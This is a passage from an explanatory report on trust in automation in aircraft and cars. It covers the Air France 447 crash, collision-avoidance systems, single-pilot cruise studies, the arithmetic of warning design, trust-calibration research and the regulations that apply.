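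The computers had registered this system uncertainty, but the displays did not show it. A message that the speeds were unreliable would have added little to what the monitoring pilot had already said, but it might have pointed him to the procedure. It could also have helped show which instruments still worked. BEA thinks he may have begun to doubt the other instruments too, because he changed the source of the attitude data (the aircraft's pitch and roll) as well as the speed data, although the attitude data had been fine. Changing the speed source made matters worse, because the flying pilot's original source was about to recover and the new one was still wrong.

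The stall warning had sounded briefly twice just after the disconnection, which may have made the crew doubt it when it came back. Another alert, a repeated chord, had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, so they may also not have registered the stall warning. The aircraft was shaking as the airflow broke up over the wing, but BEA suggests the flying pilot took the shaking as a sign of flying too fast. He later said he had the impression they "have speed", and he reduced the power.

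The flight director may have encouraged the flying pilot to keep the nose up. It consists of crossbars on the main display that show a pilot where to point the aircraft. The bars disappeared when the speed readings failed, then returned automatically whenever the data seemed valid. Four seconds before the long stall warning, they reappeared and indicated a slight nose-up movement. BEA argues that bars that disappear and return seem more believable than bars that stay on, because a pilot will assume they return only when they are right. So the flying pilot probably trusted the flight director too much and the stall warning too little at the same time. An indicator of the aircraft's overall uncertainty would not have corrected this.

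The feel of the stick gave him no warning either. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot trying to stay level has to pull harder as the speed drops, and can feel a stall approaching. In this backup mode, the A330 can slow down until it stalls without the pilot moving the stick.

By the time the captain arrived, the stall warning was misleading. The aircraft was so deeply stalled that its measured speed fell below 60 knots, which the computers treated as invalid, so the warning stopped. When the flying pilot briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Anyone judging by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. BEA thinks it was probably too late to recover by then.

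The BEA had to infer what the pilots believed from recordings of what they said and did. It presents most of its explanations as possibilities.

### Better displays or better training?

The missing message, the returning crossbars and the intermittent stall warning are all problems with how the aircraft displayed what its computers had or hadn't determined. BEA's other main findings concern training.

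Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months. They may still have needed more practice, because the exercise followed a scenario they knew about. In training, the fault could also appear as a simple disagreement between displays, without the many warnings that came with it over the Atlantic.

The pilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions years earlier. Those sessions took place at about 10,000 feet, and the trainees expected the stall warning and had prepared their response. At cruising altitude, the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller. BEA also found that airline pilots got no practice flying by hand at that height, and that Air France didn't train copilots to replace a resting captain.

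Before 2009, other crews had also met failed speed readings together with stall warnings, and the BEA found that they too tended to dismiss the warnings as false. This crew's disbelief was therefore fairly normal, and calling these two pilots unusually bad doesn't fully explain the accident. The climb made their disbelief much more dangerous, though.

It is hard to say whether a better display or better training would have made more difference. A message naming the fault only helps a pilot who knows what to do next. But a pilot who has learned to hold a safe nose angle and power setting whenever the airspeed readings fail can do so without knowing the cause.

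A third remedy was to replace the probes. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that Airbus and Air France knew about the probes' weaknesses and began modifying aircraft two days before the crash. European regulators had studied the icing problem and decided not to require the change.

French courts have disagreed about who was responsible for the AF447 crash. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). The court reversed a 2023 acquittal and blamed a failure to deal sooner with known risks, including icing of the probes and inadequate pilot training (Airways, *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*). Airbus (2026) replied that the judgment contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions, and announced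 an appeal to France's highest court. The conviction concerns legal responsibility, so it can't settle how much each factor contributed to the crash.

### Surprise and manual skill

Researchers distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is a reflex, like jumping at a loud bang, and passes quickly. Surprise comes from realising that events don't fit what you expected, and it can last until you find a better explanation. The Air France crew may have experienced both, but their continuing confusion looks more like surprise.

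In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots recover from expected and unexpected stalls in a moving simulator. The pilots followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them. Performing perfectly in a scheduled exercise therefore does not show that a pilot could do the same without warning. The experiment probably understates the problem, since anyone in a simulator half expects something to go wrong.

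*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined the common worry that automation also erodes the basic ability to fly by hand. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

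That last difficulty resembles what happened on flight 447, but the crew also flew poorly by hand. The flying pilot moved the stick almost from stop to stop as he tried to level the wings. Flying by hand in thin air with a less familiar control mode is a different skill from flying a normal approach, and pilots can't retain it if they never really learned it.

### When the automation takes control from the pilot

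Automation can also take control from pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. As of 2023, it had been credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft (Hobbs and Li, 2023, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*).

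Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so a collision-avoidance system that intervened too early would ruin their missions. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore intervenes only after a pilot would normally have pulled up.

A simplified calculation shows how little time this leaves. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height per second. About 1 g of a 5 g pull only offsets gravity, which leaves 4 g to bend the flight path:

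radius of the pull-up = 250² / (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,600 m

height lost in the pull-up = 1,600 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 215 m.

If the aircraft needs another second to roll level, it has to start recovering at about 340 metres, plus some margin for error. A pilot who means to pull out at 600 metres will do so about 2 seconds before the system would act. If the designers had set it to act at 600 metres, it would keep interrupting pilots who were about to recover anyway. Because it acts later, it mostly takes over from pilots who have lost track of the ground or lost consciousness.

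The late trigger also makes the claimed saves more believable, since few pilots could have recovered on their own after that point. But the number of saves doesn't measure how often the system has intervened unnecessarily, which matters for trust. In one study Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot said a single mistake would probably make pilots switch the system off. Hobbs and Li also cite evidence that operators grow more positive about a system as they see it behave as its developers said it would.

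The pilot has no time to decide whether to trust this system when it acts, so an uncertainty display during the dive would be useless to him. He decides beforehand, when he leaves the system switched on. A simple, predictable manoeuvre and very few false activations give him good reasons to do so.

### Trust during 200 hours of test flights

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* covers about 200 hours of testing from 2021 to 2023, whereas most trust experiments last an hour or two. The aircraft, a small two-seater, could taxi, take off, fly a route and land by itself. A safety pilot on board or a remote pilot on the ground could take over at any time.

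Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos and flight data and rated how much they had trusted the system on a scale from 0 to 1. They also rated the threshold of trust they needed to leave the system in control. This threshold rose during take-off, when the safety pilot kept his hand over the disengage switch, and was highest during landing. In cruise, trust rose slowly as the system held its course more precisely than the pilots could.

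On some flights the aircraft had to rock back and forth so that engineers could measure its stability. The test pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the system was, even though they knew the system had finer control. They seem to have wanted to feel in control, and information about the system's reliability would not have given them that feeling.

A case study like this can suggest ideas worth testing, such as that people need more trust for a landing than for a cruise, but it can't establish them. Only five people took part, they gave their ratings long after the flights, and most of the paper's authors worked for the company that was developing the system. Participants also judged their past trust partly from signs such as when the pilot had disengaged the autopilot, so the results can't show that low trust caused the disengagements.

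### One pilot alone in cruise

Long-haul airliners often carry an extra pilot so that crew members can take turns to rest. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during part of the cruise while the other sleeps, and argue that automation is already good enough to support this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this arrangement would be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit.

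*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on literature reviews, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two experiments in realistic simulators. One experiment used an A320 simulator to study sleep, fatigue and boredom, and the other used an A350 simulator to study normal flying and failures. The researchers then considered what would change in more than 20 kinds of event, from turbulence to a hijacking, if one pilot were at the controls.

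For many of these events, the problem is how long the resting pilot would take to become useful. People think less well just after waking, an effect researchers call sleep inertia.

| | Time |
|---|---|
| Useful consciousness after sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet | 15–30 seconds |
| Average time for a colleague to notice simulated subtle incapacitation | 90 seconds |
| Air France 447, from disconnection to end of recording | 4 minutes 23 seconds |
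| Sleep inertia | up to 35 minutes |
| Planned time with one pilot at the controls | 2 to 2½ hours |

If cabin pressure suddenly failed, a sleeping pilot might have 15 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask. The captain of Flight 447 returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he couldn't work out what was wrong, partly because he had missed how it began.

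The simulator results were less alarming, as crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been woken from a rest period. Few crews took part, so this is only weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. Crews also said they found it hard to work together again after an interrupted rest.

An airline could bar the waking pilot from making decisions until he had recovered from sleep inertia. In the A350 simulator, however, most participants struggled to follow such a rule. Several thought it unrealistic, especially if the resting pilot was the captain. Rutten and colleagues expect that pilots would often break the rule in an emergency, and note that people are poor judges of their own sleep inertia. Its effects are probably strongest just after waking, which is also when an emergency would put the most pressure on the pilot to step in.

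The lone pilot would also have nobody to check his work. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the error only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. A computer could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no existing solution that would replace a second pilot's checking in general. A decision aid's recommendations wouldn't replace it either, since pilots sometimes accept poor recommendations without thinking them through.

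Pilots could also struggle to stay awake. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In today's cockpit, a colleague may notice if a pilot falls asleep. Cameras can track eyelids, but Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that detects impairment as well as another pilot does. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might arrive too late, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

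A lone pilot would have to keep his seat belt fastened throughout, so even going to the toilet would be a problem. Healthy pilots take a toilet break about every two hours on average.

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data on pilot incapacitation from 1980 to 1989. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The data probably exaggerate the difference, because a lone pilot who felt ill and recovered might never have entered the accident records. The lone pilots also had much less automation than a new airliner would have, and in the proposed system a second pilot would still be on board, though asleep.

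### Responses from manufacturers, pilots and regulators

The researchers concluded that they could not currently show that flying with one pilot in cruise would be as safe as existing operations. EASA accepted this, adding that the finding took today's cockpits as its reference. Under the proposal, supporters have to show that safety would stay the same, and they haven't done so. The finding does not mean that flying with one pilot in cruise has been shown to be less safe by some measured amount.

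This is partly because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned. They said, for example, that their aircraft would monitor the pilot's condition, but not how or how reliably. Manufacturers could still argue that the study didn't assess the cockpit they are planning. The researchers could reasonably answer that nobody can approve a safeguard without seeing how well it works.

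Pilots' unions have opposed the idea, and the European Cockpit Association, which represents them at European level, has campaigned against it. Almost all the pilots in the A350 experiment also worried about losing monitoring and cross-checking. Pilots don't necessarily object to automation itself. Miller, Holley and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 pilots in *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck*, and 52% said they trusted AI to assist with pilot tasks while 19% did not, though assisting two pilots is very different from replacing one of them for two hours.

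EASA has since changed the focus of its rulemaking. Its 2025 safety plan concentrates on adding advanced cockpit technology to aircraft that still have two pilots, including tools that reduce workload and systems that monitor whether pilots are alert. EASA will consider smaller crews only if such technology proves beneficial in normal two-pilot flights, where a second pilot can notice when it fails.

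## What design lessons follow for cars and aircraft?

Designers can apply several rules from these experiments and accident reports, although few rest on more than two or three studies. The evidence for warning people early is fairly good, and the case for limiting false alarms rests largely on arithmetic. The rules about correcting people's trust and sharing the controls are more tentative because each depends mainly on one experiment.

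### Warn early about what the system can foresee

If a system detects that it may soon need help, it should warn the person even if it can't yet identify the exact problem. In simulator studies, drivers took over about half a second sooner when they could anticipate the request, and drivers in fog stayed further from other vehicles when they got a vague early vibration than when they got a precise late one. Researchers have also proposed adjusting the time allowed for taking over to each driver, but they haven't yet shown that this works better than giving every driver the same generous amount of time.

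The warning should also name the problem. This rule is based mainly on the judgement of accident investigators. The computers on Air France 447 had rejected the speed readings, but the central screen listed only the consequences of this, and the crew never started the right procedure.

Telling people what to do is riskier than showing them the problem. In the early icing experiment, wrong advice did more harm when the display told pilots how to respond than when it showed them where the ice was. A system should therefore give a command only if the command is very likely to be right, or if the person has no time to work out a response. These conditions can conflict, as when ice causes a stall near the ground.

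Systems should leave out information that people have no time to act on. A fighter pilot whose aircraft is about to hit the ground can't use an estimate of the collision-avoidance system's reliability, and a driver with two seconds left to act can't use an explanation. This recommendation rests on judgement, with some support from a study in which extra spoken information cancelled out the benefit of a reliable warning system.

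### Calculate how many warnings will be real

Before adding a warning, a designer should estimate how often it will sound when nothing is wrong. Suppose a warning catches 90% of hazards and also sounds in 5% of safe minutes. That may seem accurate, but if only 1% of minutes hold a hazard, the share of warnings that are real is

0.01 × 90% / (0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 5%) = 0.9% / 5.85% ≈ 15%.

In 1,000 minutes there are 10 hazards, and the warning sounds for 9 of them. It also sounds in about 50 of the 990 safe minutes, so more than five in six warnings are false.

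Making the warning catch every hazard would raise the share of warnings that are real only to 17%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% of safe minutes would raise it to 48%. If hazards were ten times rarer, at one minute in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the original system's warnings would be real. The designer therefore needs to know how common the hazard is in normal use, and can't get that figure from a simulator session with an emergency every few minutes.

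False alarms also reduced trust more than missed hazards did in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, according to Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. This doesn't justify accepting more misses to keep people's trust, since a miss can kill someone. The student pilots who watched for nearby traffic did better with the alert that gave more false alarms, though conflicts were so common that most of its alerts were true. A low alert threshold is a better choice when hazards are common and checking is quick than when false alarms repeatedly make a driver stop what she is doing.

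### Add a warning level only if it calls for a different response

If a warning has only a 15% chance of being correct, the driver should look up but not brake hard straight away, because braking could cause a crash with the car behind. She has to check the road first, even when the hazard is real and she has little time. A graded warning could save her that delay in the clearest cases.

Suppose the designer divides the same warnings into two levels. The strong one sounds for 60% of hazards and in 0.3% of safe minutes. The mild one sounds for another 30% of hazards and in 4.7% of safe minutes. In 1,000 minutes, the driver would get:

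| Signal | With a hazard | Without a hazard | Chance of a hazard | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong warning | 6 | 3 | 67% | Take control and get ready to brake |
| Mild warning | 3 | 47 | 6% | Look up and check |
| No warning | 1 | 940 | 0.1% | Carry on as before |

The driver can now respond at once to six of the ten hazards, and the mild warnings require only a glance, even though the detector is no better than before and gives as many false alarms in total.

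This works only if the strong warning is much more reliable than the mild one. If the strong warning sounded in 3% of safe minutes, only about 17% of strong warnings would be real, and the driver would have to check those before acting too. She would have to learn two signals but respond to both in the same way. Roughly the same thing happened to the student pilots, who still had to judge the traffic for themselves after a "maybe" alert, while the full alert became no more reliable.

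The evidence for graded warnings is mixed, and the rule about different responses rests partly on logic. Wischnewski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which people's trust took longer to adjust to alarms that indicated likelihood than to on-off alarms. A designer who tests a graded warning for only half an hour might therefore reject one that would have helped after a few weeks.

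### Prompt people when their trust is wrong

Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 studies, published between 1992 and 2023, that tried to match people's trust to what a system could do. They excluded studies that only tried to raise or lower trust. They found that people can usually tell a reliable system from an unreliable one without help, but in some studies people still trusted unreliable systems too much and reliable ones too little.

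Information about a system's uncertainty, confidence or current reliability often helped, though in some experiments it increased workload. In one experiment, unreliable cues led people to overtrust the system. One study found that explanations helped only when the system was unreliable, and another found that they helped less when the task was hard.

It's hard to say how well any of these methods calibrates trust, because most of the studies checked only whether people trusted the more reliable system more. Suppose one car is right 95% of the time and people's trust in it is 98%, while another is right 60% of the time and their trust in it is 90%. They would pass this test although they overtrust the second car by 30 points. Eighteen papers instead compared people's behaviour with the best possible behaviour, which is more informative, but people may rely on a machine because they are tired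 or busy rather than because they trust it. None of the 96 papers reported a field study, and few recruited experts.

A continuous display gives everyone the same information all the time, while an adaptive cue appears only when a person seems to be relying on the system too much or too little. For example, an operator who is right 80% of the time by herself should follow the aid in clear weather, when it is right 95% of the time, and ignore it in snow, when it is right 60% of the time. If she does this, she needs no cues, but if she keeps following the aid in snow, a cue prompts her to reconsider. She doesn't have to watch a gauge, which took up 12% of drivers' time in the heartbeat experiment.

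In an experiment by Okamura and Yamada, people used a drone to check a road for potholes. Adaptive cues helped people judge the road in bad weather, but overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the group given these cues and the group given continuous information. A review by Wischnewski and colleagues somewhat overstates this result by reporting that the group with adaptive cues outperformed the other. The review's other example is a robot that inferred how much people trusted it and adjusted its actions, which improved the human-robot team's performance. The rule to prompt people when they trust automation too much or too little therefore rests on very few studies, none of them with drivers or pilots.

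Adaptive cues also require the system to estimate how reliable it currently is, whether the operator is relying on it, and how well she would do alone. If she would be right 60% of the time in snow by following the aid but only 50% of the time alone, a cue to stop following it would make her less accurate. And if the system has failed without detecting the failure, it will give no cue when she most needs one, or even cue her to rely on it more.

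Researchers agree more on what designers should avoid. Wischnewski and colleagues call trust "unwarranted" if it comes from something unrelated to reliability, such as a human-like voice or a good reputation. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether human-like features raise trust, but if they do, they raise it as much for an unreliable system as for a reliable one.

Some experiments found that an apology after an error helped to restore trust, some found that a promise or an explanation worked better, and two found that apologies had no effect. Drivers don't learn from any of these responses whether the fault is still there. The drivers whose simulated car swerved out of its lane also regained their trust without knowing whether the fault remained. A more useful rule, based on judgement, is to tell people what went wrong and whether the system has recovered.

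### Check that a driver who looks up is ready

A car could adapt its cues better if it could estimate the driver's trust and readiness. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, discusses cars that would do this partly through conversation. For example, a car nears unfamiliar roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. She glances at the road and says she is ready. She might have understood the scene, or she might only have done what the car asked. Her answer might express confidence in the car or willingness to help, but neither shows that she can drive safely through the roadworks.

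The car's own question has made the glance weaker evidence. Suppose 10% of drivers aren't ready to take over, and a system based on gaze passes 95% of ready drivers and 10% of unready ones. The share of drivers it passes who aren't ready is

0.1 × 10% / (0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 95%) ≈ 1.2%.

Now suppose the car asks everyone to look ahead, and half of the unready drivers do so without taking in the scene. If they pass too, the share is

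0.1 × 50% / (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 95%) ≈ 5.5%.

The system measures gaze as accurately as before, but it now wrongly passes five times as many unready drivers. So designers should test a readiness estimate with the same prompts the car will use. This recommendation comes from an expert and rests more on logic than on experiments.

If the same voice gives route advice, explains hazards and asks for takeovers, a driver might start to trust the car's driving because its restaurant suggestions were good. Feng presents this as a possibility to investigate. The experiments that Wischnewski and colleagues review offer some evidence that distrust can spread, since the failure of one part of a system reduced trust in the whole. To test whether trust spreads too, researchers could vary the quality of the advice and the driving separately.

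There is still no evidence that such a car would improve takeovers. On a test track, conversation changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they seemed, but Feng notes that the reported analysis didn't establish whether they took over better. She recommends experiments that assign prompts at random and also record when the system stays silent. Otherwise, a prompt may seem to help only because the car used it in easy situations or with responsive drivers. She also recommends tests over repeated trips, including trips after a software update, when a driver's expectations may no longer match how the car behaves.

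Talking takes time, so the car must be able to keep driving safely while it waits for an answer. Feng therefore suggests planning the conversation and the driving together. A question is worthwhile only if the answer would improve the car's decision enough to justify the attention and time that asking takes.

### Let the driver steer with the car while supervising it

A takeover request transfers the whole task at once. Designers call this traded control because either the person or the machine is steering at any moment. In shared control, both steer together. A common version is haptic shared control, in which a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the car's planned path. The driver keeps her hands on the wheel, feels which way the motor is turning it, and can push back if she disagrees, so she is already steering if the car makes a mistake.

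George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared shared and traded control with 24 drivers aged 23 to 36. The drivers wore a virtual reality headset and steered a simulated car along a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming ones. Each drove four trials with each type of control. In the traded mode, drivers took full control by pushing the wheel with more than a slight force. The automation began to take back control once the driver's force had stayed below that level for over a second.

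In each of these trials, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning. Drivers reacted faster with shared control, and their minimum time to collision was longer by about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.03). The maximum force they needed was also lower.

The time to collision is the most convincing of these results because the researchers measured it the same way in both modes. They timed reactions from the driver's first push against the automation with shared control, but from the moment the driver gained authority with traded control. Drivers also made more takeovers with shared control, but some of that increase may reflect how the researchers defined a takeover in that mode, since they counted one every time a driver began to push against the automation.

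Traded control also had a disadvantage that a carmaker could remove, because George and colleagues left out warnings and takeover requests. They say that neither mode represented the best available design and describe their results as preliminary. All the participants came from the university community, knew that the car might fail, and encountered eight failures in about 14 minutes of driving. People who had used the car for months without a failure might hold the wheel loosely and let the car steer.

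Drivers disliked strong resistance from the wheel. The more their steering conflicted with the car's, the less they felt that it understood them, although the car was only following a fixed path and couldn't understand them. Drivers who reacted later to the failures also tended to report having more control, contrary to what the researchers expected. Designers therefore shouldn't treat drivers' feeling of control as evidence that they will avoid a crash.

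For silent failures, only this one small experiment supports the rule that drivers who have to supervise the car should keep steering it. The rule suits Level 2 but not hands-free driving, and it would defeat the purpose of a Level 3 car, whose driver is allowed to do something else. A Level 3 car could instead return control in stages, for instance steering first and speed later. But drivers of the simulated Level 2 car often didn't understand which function had stopped, so the designer would have to make each stage very obvious.

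### Explain the limits before the first drive

People should learn what a system can't do before they depend on it. In a driving simulator study by Khastgir and colleagues, which Wischnewski and colleagues review, drivers who learned about the car's capabilities and limits had fewer accidents with the less capable car. They also trusted both the more capable car and the less capable one more, though the fall in accidents is more important than the trust ratings. Their higher trust in the less capable car was not necessarily overtrust, since it may have come from knowing when to step in.

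Kraus and colleagues got similar results when they told people about a system's reliability and reputation before they used it. People who enjoy thinking things through relied more on the reliability information, so a written description may help some owners much less than others. Leichtmann and colleagues found that teaching people how a system worked helped less than explaining its individual decisions. Several studies therefore support the rule to describe limits beforehand, but none shows that a description is enough.

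An introduction to a system can also mislead. Rechkemmer and colleagues gave people false information about a system's reliability, and people soon disregarded it in favour of what they saw. People can correct a false description this way only if failures are common enough to see. The driver of a car that very rarely fails could believe an exaggerated claim for years, so an accurate initial description matters more when failures are rarer.

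The description should cover the situations in which a driver has to act. Ford's manual, for example, left out the speed above which its cruise control would not slow for stationary vehicles. The carmaker could build a limit this simple into the car by switching off hands-free mode above that speed. That would protect drivers who never read the manual. It wouldn't help with every failure, but it would be more dependable than asking drivers to remember a number.

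For pilots, the corresponding rule is to practise failures the way they happen in flight, including the surprise and the other alarms. This rule is based on the Air France investigation and on the experiment in which pilots recovered less well from a stall they didn't expect. Wischnewski and colleagues also suggest training to soften the effect of a sudden drop in reliability. In one experiment, people rated a system that fell from perfect to 80% reliability as worse than one that had been 80% reliable all along.

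### What regulators ask for

European aviation guidance on AI is further along than the rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on artificial intelligence and invited comments until 12 August. The previous issue, published in March 2024, added guidance on human-AI teaming. The proposed issue extends the framework to more techniques and to advanced automation, where the person may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation.

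EASA's levels don't match the ones for cars. An AI system that helps pilots gather information or make decisions, such as the icing aid, is Level 1. A Level 2 system makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. A Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention. So a driver watching the road in a Level 2 car has a different job from a pilot working with a Level 2 system.

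In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September, EASA (2026) asks for a "clear and workable human role", including training, responsibility, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from problems. It says that putting a human in the loop is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the role they give a person is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Many of the arrangements in these experiments would be hard to defend as realistic, especially those that require someone to watch a reliable machine for hours.

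None of this guidance is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, covering assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Developers are already building cockpit aids. One of these, a finalist in an EASA competition, helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, and its developer says the pilot still makes the decisions.

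The rules for cars are narrower and more precise. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. The car must give the driver at least 10 seconds to take over, and it must show whether the system is on and whether it has failed. A takeover request must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and it must become more intense within 4 seconds. The regulation doesn't require the car to show how uncertain it is. That seems reasonable for now, because few experiments have tested such displays and some of them take a lot of effort to use.

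UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 assistance, requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to warn her if she isn't. It also bars carmakers from describing the system in a way that misleads customers about its abilities. This ban fits fairly well with the evidence on how systems are introduced to drivers. The monitoring requirement is useful, but the fatal Ford crashes show that a camera can rate a driver as attentive when she isn't. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, so American drivers may not get the same protections.

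### Where cars and aircraft need different rules

Cars and aircraft need different rules mainly because a car can usually stop, while an aircraft has to keep flying. A Level 3 car should bring itself to a safe stop if the driver doesn't respond, whatever its designers believe about the driver's readiness. An autopilot that has lost its speed data has no equivalent option, so the aircraft should make it as easy as possible for the pilots to fly without that data. It should show them which instruments still work, and they need to have practised holding a safe nose angle and power setting.

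Pilots and drivers also differ greatly in training. An airline can send every pilot to a simulator and check the results, while a carmaker can't assume that the owner has read the manual or that the driver is the owner. Car designers should therefore build limits into the system where they can and keep the remaining instructions short. Designers of cockpit aids can expect users to know more, such as how the age of a radar picture affects the choice of a detour.

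Detailed reasons for a recommendation are worth showing to a two-pilot crew, because in cruise one pilot can fly while the other questions the recommendation or compares airports. A driver is usually the only person who can check the car's behaviour and may have only seconds to do it. A single pilot's situation is closer to the driver's, so designers of single-pilot aircraft should plan for a person who has nobody else to correct a mistake.

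These distinctions rest on judgement, because the experiments gave drivers and pilots different tasks and so can't show how much each factor matters. They also depend on the time available, not just the vehicle. Pilots close to the ground may have as little time as a driver and need equally brief warnings. A car that predicts the end of a motorway section ten minutes ahead can give its driver time to put away her work, look around and ask questions.
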